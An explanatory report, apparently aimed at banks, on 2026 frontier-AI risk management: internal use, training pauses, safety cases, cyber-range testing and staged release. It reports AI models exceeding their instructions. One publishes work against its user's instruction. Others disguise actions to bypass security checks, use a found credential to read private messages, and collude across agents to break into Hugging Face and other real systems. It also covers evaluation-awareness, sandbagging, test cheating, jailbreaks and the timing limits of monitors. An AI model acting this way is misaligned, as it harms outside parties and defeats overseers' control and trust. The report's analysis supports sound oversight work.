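It is harder to establish that a model has learned an unintended goal. Training adjusts a model's behaviour to raise a score, but several goals can produce the same score on the training tasks and lead to different actions only in situations that training did not cover. One reason to doubt that models acquire ambitious hidden goals is that their training tasks last hours or days, which seems more likely to teach them to seek immediate rewards than to plan for years. This doubt applies less to simple habits such as cheating and concealment, for which the direct evidence is stronger.

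Some training mistakes have already affected models that customers use. Developers check a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, for signs of trouble. They try not to let this text influence the training score, because the model could learn to leave out whatever lowers its score. Delaney and colleagues note at least two incidents, affecting Claude Mythos Preview, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, in which Anthropic accidentally let the text influence the score. Anthropic was unsure how much its mistake with Mythos Preview had changed the final model's reasoning.

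### Why developers use the best model themselves first

OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before releasing it in 2023. Anthropic used an early version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before announcing the model. These periods seem to have become shorter, though companies often don't publish them. The only known figure for GPT-5 is the three weeks of access given to METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. OpenAI may have tested the model for longer.

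Developers need some of the time before release to find faults and add safeguards. During that time, they can also use the model to write software and help build its successor. A company that gains enough from this has a reason to delay release, since releasing the model would give competitors the same help. Delaney and colleagues expect this incentive to widen the gap between the models companies use internally and those they sell.

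An internal model often has fewer safeguards than the version customers get. Staff may use a "helpful-only" version, without the usual refusals, to find out what someone could do with the model if its safeguards failed. Anthropic used such a version of Mythos Preview in a trial that tested whether the model helped people with virology. An internal model may also have access to the developer's code, training systems, security controls and even weights. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview a 24-hour review before staff began using it.

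Delaney and colleagues classify the risks of internal use by who causes the harm. In autonomous misbehaviour, the model acts harmfully on its own initiative. In an insider threat, an employee or contractor misuses, steals or tampers with the model. Either can succeed only with means, motive and opportunity.

| Factor | Autonomous misbehaviour | Insider threat |
|---|---|---|
| Means | Can the model do the damage and conceal it? | How much more could someone do with this model than with a public one? |
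| Motive | Has the model cheated, deceived or ignored limits in tests or in use? | Do vetting or past security violations give cause for concern? |
| Opportunity | What can the model access, and who monitors it? | Who has access, and would the controls catch abuse? |

The resulting harm could be sabotage of the developer's research, including the training of later models. It could also be catastrophic misuse, such as work on biological weapons or a large cyberattack, or theft of the weights. Because all three factors have to be present, the probability of harm can be written as a product:

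P(harm) = P(means) × P(motive, given means) × P(opportunity, given both)

If the probabilities of means, motive and opportunity are each 10%, multiplying them gives a risk of 0.1%. If the model improves until it certainly has the means, the risk rises to 1% with the other two unchanged. Delaney and colleagues give no such numbers, but they expect arguments based on a lack of means to weaken as models improve. Because controls on opportunity can also fail, they expect evidence about motive to become the most important. This evidence is hard to obtain because models sometimes behave better when they appear to recognise a test.

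The classification leaves out ordinary errors, such as faulty code a model writes because a task is too hard for it. That is reasonable for a study of deliberate harm, but a bank would need to add them. Another weakness is that the guide accepts internal use if it adds no meaningful risk beyond what public AI systems already pose. Each release raises that baseline, so each step could pass while the total risk kept growing.

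### A long-running model inside OpenAI

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a case in which internal use revealed problems that testing had missed. OpenAI gave some employees monitored access to a general-purpose model that could work alone for very long periods and had disproved a well-known mathematical conjecture. Earlier models usually stopped when they met a barrier, but this one often kept looking for a way around it.

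In one task, the model found a faster way to train a small language model. Its user had told it to post the results only on the company's internal messaging system, but the public benchmark's instructions were to submit them to a public website. The model spent about an hour finding a gap in its restrictions and then published the work. OpenAI soon closed the submission but could not undo the leak, because other participants had already seen the work. At least six later records cited it, though the leak did little obvious harm.

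In another task, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions. When a security check blocked it, it disguised what it was doing and bypassed the check. It stated this purpose openly in both its messages and its written reasoning. Each action could have looked acceptable on its own, so approving actions one at a time did not protect against the sequence.

OpenAI paused internal access to the model, turned the failures into new tests, and trained the model to remember instructions better over long tasks. It also added a monitor that examines the whole sequence of actions and can pause the work until a user checks it. When OpenAI replayed a small set of earlier failures, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and the company judged everything they missed to be minor. It then restored limited access and reported no serious evasion of the safeguards over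 the next several weeks.

OpenAI found the problems while it could still withdraw the model, which supports starting with a small, closely watched group. The evidence that the repairs worked is weaker. OpenAI gave no detection rates and judged the severity of the misses itself, and the model may not have repeated its earlier behaviour in the replays. A monitor tuned to known failures may also do worse on new ones.

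### The training pauses of 2026

After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI paused research in which frontier models could run code or use tools with internet access. It also had early evidence that its next model, GPT-6 Astra, might reach the "Critical" capability threshold for hacking. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability, set in advance, at which a developer says it will add safeguards or hold back.

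In August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* says the company wanted time to strengthen its research systems and monitoring. OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run paused for longer while it studied smaller runs, then restarted it on 28 August, according to its later post *Path to Astra*.

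Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the monitoring in the new safeguards added an estimated 20% to the computing used to run the monitored models. OpenAI aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern arising. Staff then had up to 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm before they were expected to pause the work. If both steps took the full time, an agent could continue for an hour, about as long as the long-running model had needed to reach a public website.

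In a 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic said it had halted outside evaluations of hacking ability and paused higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. A reinforcement learning environment is a simulated workplace, with tools, tasks and scoring, in which a model practises.

The September incident led OpenAI to stop training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. Training resumed on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, a Russian-language report. By November this was general policy. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that frontier training should have no live internet access, and that a model must pass a safety review before moving from research to internal use and from there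 to release. For Astra, OpenAI had already added a compulsory alignment evaluation, which tests whether the model acts as intended, before wider internal use.

Anthropic separately delayed the pre-training of new advanced models by six weeks. It said the delay was unrelated to any security incident, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report that cites TechCrunch. Delaying pre-training prevents more risk than pausing later training, because there is no new model yet to steal or use.

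These episodes show that developers can pause despite competition, but not that they would accept a long pause. OpenAI's training pauses lasted days or weeks, the company chose when to end them, and both followed incidents that its safeguards had failed to prevent. The August pause also responded to a capability warning, so it was partly the kind of precaution that thresholds are supposed to produce.

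### Safety cases before large training runs

On 28 September OpenAI proposed that developers produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would amount to a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Other safety-critical industries have long used safety cases. *Safety cases for frontier AI* had already suggested in 2024 that AI developers use them to explain why a system is safe enough to develop as well as to deploy.

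A safety case starts with a claim, such as "this run will not harm outside systems", and divides it into smaller claims that someone can check. One might be that the model cannot reach the internet, supported by the results of attempted break-outs. Another might be that staff would stop an escape in time, supported by drills. Critics can then challenge a particular claim or piece of evidence instead of a general assurance.

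The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes what OpenAI wants these arguments to cover. Developers would remove training tasks that reward cheating and penalise attempts to exploit the rest. They would measure how often a model recognises that it is being tested, and stop training if that rate reached a set limit. Automated scorers would not see the model's chain of thought, which should help keep it reliable enough to monitor. Developers would also use partly trained models to attack the barriers around training, keep tamper-proof records of agents' actions, and use a monitor that can automatically pause a run.

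OpenAI concedes the most serious technical objection to safety cases for AI, which is that they can't yet be as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants because new abilities emerge as models improve. Engineers can test a part before it goes into an aircraft, but a developer writing a safety case before a training run has to make claims about a model that doesn't exist yet. The developer could write the case for only part of the training run and revise it at each checkpoint (a saved copy of the partly trained model), but an ability might still appear between checkpoints.

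There is also no agreed standard for how safe is safe enough. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) lists setting risk criteria and deciding whether to accept a risk among the field's unresolved problems. Without such a standard, a company can write a clear safety argument and still choose a threshold that its planned run will meet.

The proposal covers only reinforcement learning, not internal use, where the long-running model caused trouble, or pre-training, where poisoned web text is most likely to enter. According to The Insider, OpenAI now requires an approved safety case for any research job in which a model acts as an agent. This is broader than the proposal in one respect, but the company still approves its own work. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi doubted that the plan would be sufficient but thought that fully carrying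 it out would be a large improvement.

Competition is a further obstacle, and OpenAI used the competitive cost of its September pause to argue for industry-wide standards, as News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports. Under its proposal of 30 November, developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before crossing shared capability thresholds. OpenAI suggested defining these partly by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text:

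perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ)

N is the number of tokens in the text, and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. If that probability is always one quarter, the perplexity is 4. It falls toward 1 as the model's predictions improve. But according to InfoCom, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity values are hard to compare between developers and don't reflect the gains from step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore become much more capable as an agent without crossing a threshold based on perplexity alone.

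### What a bank can know and what it inherits

A bank usually learns about this stage late and from the developer. It can read announcements of pauses, as well as published risk reports and system cards, which describe how the developer tested a model. It generally can't inspect the training text, the scoring of tasks or the full record of misbehaviour during internal use.

Outside assessors may fill some of the gap. ITPro reports that OpenAI has agreed to give four organisations access to internal models and other material. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, Apollo Research will study whether models could work covertly against their developer, Goodfire will analyse models during training, and Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests. A bank could learn more from their public reports than from OpenAI's assurances,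 although OpenAI still controls the assessors' access.

A bank that adopts a model also takes on any defects that remain in it. For example, a coding agent that tends to game tests might repair the bank's program for calculating loan interest so that every test passes, but leave the calculation wrong for cases the tests omit. The bank would do better to check the work against cases the agent has never seen. It would also do better to test a model on agent tasks as well as in chat, because in Anthropic's experiment, misbehaviour that had disappeared from chat still occurred in agent tasks.

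Testing can miss rare failures. If a defect appears independently in one task out of 10,000, a bank that runs 1,000 tests has about a 90% chance of missing it. The bank would need about 30,000 tests for a 95% chance of seeing it once. Even millions of tests would miss a backdoor that responds only to a secret phrase if none of them contained the phrase. This is a reason to limit what a model can do without human approval, however well it performs in trials.

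The bank may also have to wait longer for new models. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* predicts that the August controls will lengthen release cycles. OpenAI said it would not pass monitoring costs directly to customers. A delay would inconvenience a bank that has planned around a new model, but it may prevent a more expensive repair later.

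A new model can be built on the same base model as a faulty one. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after finding that it was more deceptive than its predecessor and more inclined to exceed its instructions. According to thezvi, the company hopes to use the same base model for further reinforcement learning and later GPT-6 models. Those models could inherit the faults if the faults came from the base, but a new training run may avoid them if they came from Astra's later training. A bank therefore has reason to ask its supplier which models share a base.

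## What testing before release can show

Before releasing a model, a developer tests it to decide who should get access and which safeguards it needs. A dangerous-capability test measures whether the model can do something harmful, such as break into a computer network, when someone tries hard to make it. Testers usually switch off the safeguards first, because refusals would hide what the model can do. A safeguard test measures whether someone can get harmful help from the version of the model that customers will use. A conduct test measures whether the model does harmful things that nobody asked for, such as ignoring a restriction to finish a task.

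These tests support different arguments for release. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) explains that a developer can argue that a model cannot cause a certain harm, that safeguards would prevent it, or that the model is unlikely to attempt it. Once a capability test shows that the model can cause the harm, the developer has to rely on safeguards and the model's conduct, which are harder to measure because they depend on what people and the model will do after release.

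OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) includes results of all three kinds for GPT-6 Astra. The model could find unknown flaws in well-protected software and build working attacks on them. It refused 91.5% of a set of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past refusals), compared with 59% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also gave both models very hard hacking tasks with tempting but off-limits targets nearby. GPT-5.6 Sol went after those targets in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did.

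A refusal rate of 91.5% offers limited protection against someone who keeps trying. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten attempts worked would be:

1 − 0.915¹⁰ ≈ 59%

This is not an estimate of the actual risk, because real attempts are not independent and OpenAI has further defences, including classifiers and closer monitoring of risky accounts. But the 91.5% comes from OpenAI's own set of jailbreaks, and attackers can invent others. In February 2026 AISI described an automated technique that produces jailbreaks even for the best-defended systems.

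### Thresholds and the decisions they led to

OpenAI's policy on severe risks, the Preparedness Framework, sets a Critical threshold for hacking. A model reaches it if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a general goal. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that its Astra model had reached this threshold. On 1 September, it concluded that Astra had reached it, the first OpenAI model to do so.

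Astra scored 100% on a benchmark of known flaws, but OpenAI suspected that the model might have seen some of them in training. It therefore built a new test from 20 flaws in browser software that had become known more recently. Astra did much better on this test than GPT-5.6 Sol and also found two previously unknown flaws. In tests led by experts, Astra broke out of a hardened browser and took full control of a hardened operating system. This is strong evidence that Astra can defeat well-protected software. OpenAI used its own judgement to decide whether this amounted to "many" critical systems.

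The Critical rating required safeguards against malicious users and unauthorised actions by the model, both during development and before release. OpenAI trained Astra to refuse more reliably, added monitoring that can stop it mid-task, and limited who could use its most advanced hacking skills. It then decided these measures were sufficient and released the model on 3 September. AISI published evidence supporting the Critical rating three months later, according to CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy*, a Romanian news report.

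Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, a lower one for help with making known weapons and a higher one for help with making new ones. The company found that Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, had reached only the lower threshold. Anthropic therefore had to rely on safeguards to prevent the model from helping with known weapons, but could still argue that it was unable to help with new ones. That claim is difficult for an outsider to verify. Testers can let a model attack a simulated network and see whether it succeeds, but they cannot build a weapon to see whether the model's advice works. They have to infer the answer from questions and from trials of separate steps.

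Thresholds matter less if the developer can continue without the safeguards they require. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic used to pledge to pause development if it lacked those safeguards. Semafor reported that under the February 2026 revision, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The argument for this change is that a company that pauses alone lets rivals who may be less careful take the lead. The drawback is that the pledge no longer applies in a close race, when the pressure to neglect safety is greatest.

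Weak wording was already common before the revision, when Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies' policies against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. Most of the companies used phrases such as "may consider" for decisions as serious as a pause. Several measured risk relative to competitors, which could let standards fall across the whole industry. An outsider may therefore learn that a model has crossed a threshold and still be unable to predict what the developer will do.

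### Simulated attacks on company networks

AISI measures hacking ability with cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model tries to take over. The 32-step attack on which DeepSeek-V4-Pro did poorly takes place on a range called The Last Ones. The range has about 20 computers in four sections, and its designers built in the weaknesses an attacker needs. The model starts with access to the network and can use up to 100 million tokens per run.

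In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 runs, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best. Its results were still improving at the token limit, so AISI expected it to get further with more tokens. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a later version of the model finished in 6 of 10 runs. That version was also the first model to complete Cooling Tower, a range based on industrial equipment, which it did in 3 of 10 runs. By July GPT-5.6 Sol had the best result on The Last Ones, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*.

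Success on The Last Ones showed that a model could take over a small, poorly defended network once it was inside. The range had no security staff, few defensive tools and no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with help from the security company SpecterOps and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). Zero Energy simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research, with separate networks for office work, administration and research. The goal was to gain administrative control of the research network, and the designers planted no route to it. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve the range.

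AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that both models solved Zero Energy, its hardened cyber range, in every run they completed. GPT-5.6 Sol, the best model on the older range in July, failed every time. A typical run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 with GPT-6 Astra, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The models formed hypotheses, designed experiments and built their own tools, behaviour AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges.

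Zero Energy was still easier to attack than a well-run bank's network in some ways. It had automated protection but no security team to notice an intruder and respond. AISI had switched off one important Windows defence because it did not work properly in the simulation. Mathur notes in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that a setup error also gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI intended, although they still had no login credentials. The result is therefore better evidence of what the models can do inside a network than of whether they can get in.

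The NCSC said the test does not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. But it thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some UK company networks on their own. It advised organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date.

### What ten runs can establish

Because a run on a cyber range is long and expensive, testers usually do only a few, and chance has a large effect on the count. If a model succeeds in a share p of runs, the probability of exactly k successes in n independent runs is:

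P(k) = [n! / (k!(n − k)!)] × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

For 3 successes in 10, the formula gives a 95% interval of about 7% to 65%. Three or more successes would occur only 2.5% of the time if the true rate were about 7%, as would three or fewer if it were about 65%.

| Range | Model | Successful runs | 95% interval for the true rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, April | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
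| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 72% to 100% |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 74% to 100% |

The intervals for the two versions of Mythos Preview overlap widely. If both versions had the same ability, a difference at least as large as 3 successes against 6 would still occur about 37% of the time, so the results on The Last Ones are weak evidence that the later version had improved. Its three completions of Cooling Tower make an improvement more plausible. Small differences between models are even weaker evidence of a difference in ability. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives AISI's count for GPT-5.5 on The Last Ones as 2 of 10, while AISI's May post gives 3 of 10.

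The exact success rate matters less for judging danger than it seems, because an attacker can try again. If the true rate is 30%, five attempts have an 83% chance of at least one success, and even at 7% the chance is 30%. One success shows that a model can complete the attack under the test conditions, while a set of failures is much weaker evidence that it can't.

### Failures too rare to appear in tests

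With safeguards and conduct, the hope is to see no failures at all. If a model fails in a share p of tasks, the chance of seeing no failure in n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest failure rate that a clean result leaves plausible:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. A hundred tests without a failure are therefore compatible with a failure rate of up to about 3%. *Path to Astra* does not report how many tests Astra's perfect record with the off-limits targets is based on, so readers cannot calculate the corresponding limit.

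A fault that occurs once in 10,000 tasks would probably not appear in a bank's 1,000 tests, and it has only about a 1% chance of appearing in 100. If customers give the model ten million tasks a day, the same fault occurs about 1,000 times a day. Release can therefore reveal within hours a fault that months of testing missed, but by then the fault is affecting customers.

*GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, a post by the software security company Socket, reports a simulation in which monitors raised 34 serious flags over Astra's behaviour in 54,218 tasks. That is about one flag per 1,600 tasks, so a tester who tried 100 tasks would have had a 94% chance of seeing none. In one case, Astra altered a deployment script to get around a safeguard on a live system. In another, it used a credential it had found to read private messages.

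At that rate, a bank that gave the model 200,000 tasks a day would see about 125 serious flags daily. The true number could be very different because a bank's tasks may not resemble the simulated ones, and a flag does not always mean harm. Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol, which received 73 serious flags, but a safer model can still produce more incidents than its predecessor if people use it much more.

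### Models that recognise tests

A conduct test is informative only if the model behaves as it would outside the test. An agent can learn a lot about its surroundings, as AISI showed in an experiment it described in April 2026. The institute ran OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in a closed environment on its research platform. Despite AISI's initial countermeasures, the agent identified the institute and one of the human operators, and reconstructed a timeline of some of AISI's research.

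Suppose a model breaks its instructions in 5% of ordinary tasks, but recognises 80% of tests and always follows them in those. Testers would observe a failure rate of only 1%, because the model would fail 5% of the 20% of tests it didn't recognise. Running more tests would make the estimate more precise, but it would stay near 1%. A model that recognises a capability test can also distort the result by deliberately performing below its ability, which researchers call sandbagging.

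Scores can also be too high. In July AISI reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. If a model finds the answer through a flaw in the test, its score does not show that it can do the intended task, though the model may have shown other worrying skills.

The setting of a conduct test can reverse the ranking of two models. Astra never went after the off-limits targets in OpenAI's test, while GPT-5.6 Sol often did. But in a simulation AISI published on 28 September, Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. These attacks tamper with software that other people rely on. Astra completed one in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Next Web. AISI had switched off OpenAI's hacking classifiers for this test.

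Both results can be correct. The two simulations tempted the models to misbehave in different ways, and Astra's greater skill may have let it complete attacks that Sol could not have. Astra may also have recognised OpenAI's test more easily, though neither result establishes this. The comparison does show that a perfect score in one setting does not prove reliable conduct in others.

### New tools and short deadlines

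A capability result applies to the model, tools and computing budget used in the test. AISI caps its shorter hacking tasks at 2.5 million tokens each so that it can compare models over time. Under that cap, GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt. When AISI removed the cap, the model also solved the sixth every time, so the cap had caused its earlier failures on that task.

AISI expects that better supporting software, a larger budget or a human guiding the agent could also improve the results on Zero Energy. People can add all of these after release. On 29 September, nearly four weeks after launch, OpenAI extended Astra's system card to cover "dots", always-on agents that run on the model. Ziosi and colleagues note that methods for anticipating misuse are still immature. If a bank connects a model to its payment system, the developer has probably never tested the two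 together, so the bank has to.

Time also limits testing. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra less than four weeks after saying that it could not rule out a Critical rating. Twelve runs of Astra on Zero Energy, at 42.6 hours each, would take AISI about three weeks one after another or about two days in parallel. People would still have to study the records to see whether the model had cheated or done something unexpected.

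Some of the most useful evidence about Astra therefore came after its release. OpenAI updated some of its alignment evaluations and published Astra's new results on 22 September. AISI published its findings on supply-chain attacks six days later and those on Zero Energy in December. A longer wait before release would have helped with some of these, but no fixed waiting period could guarantee that the right test would exist in time.

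### Tests that harmed outsiders

Hacking tests combine a capable model, weakened safeguards and an instruction to attack something. If the barriers around the test fail, the model may attack real systems.

In the largest known case, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test called ExploitGym broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July 2026. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. METR, which investigated independently, reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that they seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers.

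Communication between agents also makes estimates of how often rare failures occur less reliable, because those estimates treat each test as independent. One agent's discovery can change what hundreds of others do, and a thousand tests of single agents would give little warning of that.

Based on later tests, OpenAI believes the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the attack. If so, Hugging Face was in more danger from the test than from ordinary customers using the same models. OpenAI paused some training to secure it better and turned the hardest ExploitGym tasks into the test with off-limits targets.

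AISI had an incident of its own later that month, while comparing two cyber ranges in 122 runs with seven models. It had given the agents internet access so that they could find their own tools, as a real attacker would. It told them which simulated networks they could attack, but not how they could use the internet. OpenAI (2026) says that AISI identified 19 events outside the permitted scope, two involving GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest another developer's models. Most involved Claude Mythos 5, according to the software developer Simon Willison, who found the outcome unsurprising given the open internet access and disabled classifiers. AISI said the agents had taken sustained action against real people and organisations. It noticed three days into the evaluation, when its monitoring detected unusual data transfers, and contained the activity within about an hour.

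A simpler mistake caused another breach at Irregular, a company that tests models for developers. Irregular told OpenAI's models that they had no internet access, but a setup error had left them connected. The fictional target in one exercise happened to share its name with a real website, and a model broke into that site, apparently mistaking it for part of the simulation. Irregular paused the evaluations, and the affected parties were told. Irregular also reported related incidents involving other developers' models in the same environment.

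Anthropic, Meta and Google have disclosed breaches as well. Anadolu Agency reported in July that Anthropic's Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April. In one case, Mythos 5 published malicious software that ran on 15 systems.

After these incidents, OpenAI began reviewing how outside testers handle internet access, isolation, monitoring and the conditions for stopping a test. AISI announced security changes to its evaluations on 1 October. It ran Zero Energy with the internet off and separately monitored what the models did. Turning the internet off protects outsiders but makes the test less realistic, because a real attacker can download tools and look up information. Zero Energy may therefore understate what the Astra models could do with an open connection.

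## Staged release and the argument for it

In a staged release, a developer gives successively larger groups access to a model and decides after each step whether to continue. The first group uses the model on real work, which can expose problems that tests missed, at a point when the developer can still hold the model back. When the danger is hacking, developers also argue that a staged release gives the people who maintain important software time to repair it before attackers have similar tools.

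A gradual rollout looks similar to a staged release, but the developer has already decided to give the model to everyone. It spreads delivery over days or weeks because it is short of chips or wants to catch technical faults. With permanently restricted access, the developer has no plan to widen the group. OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber is now an example, since only customers who already have approval can use it and OpenAI will remove it from its programming interface (API) on 1 February 2027.

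A developer can also sell one model with two levels of safeguards. According to *How to Use Claude Mythos*, an unofficial guide from mythos.one, Anthropic describes Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 as the same model. Fable 5.1, on general sale since 1 September 2026, declines high-risk requests about hacking and the life sciences, or passes them to another Claude model. Mythos 5.1 relaxes those limits for vetted defenders and researchers.

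A release is staged only if what the developer learns from one group of users could delay or stop access for the next. A single launch can therefore be staged for some abilities and not for others, as GPT-6 Astra's was.

### From GPT-2 to the gradient of release

OpenAI made staged release widely known in 2019 with GPT-2, a language model that it feared people would use to produce fake news and spam. It published the weights of a small version in February and larger versions in May and August. In November it published the full version, which had 1.5 billion weights, and reported no strong evidence of misuse. Two recent graduates had published a replication of the full version in August, so the restriction had partly failed before OpenAI lifted it.

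Irene Solaiman, who had worked on the GPT-2 release, placed staged release on a scale of openness in her 2023 paper *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*. The scale runs from models that never leave the developer, through staged release, website access, API access and downloadable weights, to full openness. Each step toward openness lets more outsiders study the model but gives the developer less control over misuse.

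OpenAI could not undo any step of the GPT-2 release because people had downloaded the weights, but Anthropic and OpenAI could still withdraw their restricted 2026 models.

### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic gave a group of technology and security companies access to Claude Mythos Preview, as Fortune (2026) reported. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* names eleven outside launch partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. JPMorganChase was the only bank among them. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access.

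Partners could use the model for defensive security work, and Anthropic promised to share what it learned with the whole industry. The company committed up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. The listed price was $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. At roughly ten tokens a line, reading a bank's 10 million lines of code once would cost about $2,500. A real search would cost far more because the model has to reread the code and test possible flaws, but for a large bank, getting access was a bigger barrier than the price.

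By 22 May the roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, according to Anthropic's progress report *Project Glasswing* (2026). Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems and classed 400 of them as high or critical. The model also helped an unnamed partner bank detect and stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer after a criminal had taken over a customer's email account and made fake phone calls.

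Anthropic announced the second step on 2 June in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). It would extend access to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries, provided each met Anthropic's security requirements. The new group included power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware organisations, which the first group had largely lacked. Many were suppliers whose code other organisations rely on.

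Banks outside the United States had less certain access to Mythos. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models* mentions reports that the White House was encouraging banks to use Mythos to find weaknesses. The Paypers reported that Anthropic would extend access to UK financial institutions. But on 1 June, *OpenAI Expands GPT-5.5-Cyber Access to UK Banks Amid Anthropic's Restrictions* (Miller, 2026) described British and European institutions as barred from the model. US export controls then interrupted the programme. Mythos Preview never reached the general public, who got Fable 5.1 instead.

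### OpenAI's Daybreak programme and GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI started with a wider group. It launched a pilot called Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026, alongside GPT-5.3-Codex. In mid-April it added a specialised model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, with $10 million in grants for vetted security organisations. Dataconomy (2026) reported that OpenAI planned to offer the next model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, to governments, operators of critical infrastructure, security vendors, cloud platforms and financial institutions. According to Miller, nine UK banks had it by 1 June.

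OpenAI launched Daybreak, its wider cybersecurity programme, which combined this model with an agent for securing code. On 10 August the company added GPT-5.6-Cyber for vetted defenders. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many of them had been complaining that frontier models refused legitimate work.

OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra Critical for hacking, then gave its most advanced hacking abilities first to a small group of "alpha testers" responsible for protecting critical infrastructure. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features*, reported that the group included the US government and companies in the trusted access programme, but that OpenAI declined to name the companies. It is therefore not public whether they included a bank.

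On 3 September OpenAI began releasing Astra to a limited set of enterprise customers, including Daybreak members, and promised it to paying ChatGPT users and API customers "in the coming days". The version for those customers refuses advanced hacking tasks. An OpenAI spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the limited start would also give the company time to add computing capacity, because Astra is a very large model. Enterprise customers had to switch Astra on themselves, according to 9to5Mac, so a bank with a ChatGPT contract did not get it automatically.

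By the end of November, OpenAI had arranged access as follows:

| Level | Who can have it | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6-Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Ordinary customers | Normal safeguards | No access |
| Daybreak Blue | Approved individuals and organisations | Normal safeguards, unless the organisation also has Red approval | No access |
| Daybreak Red | Approved businesses and enterprises | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |

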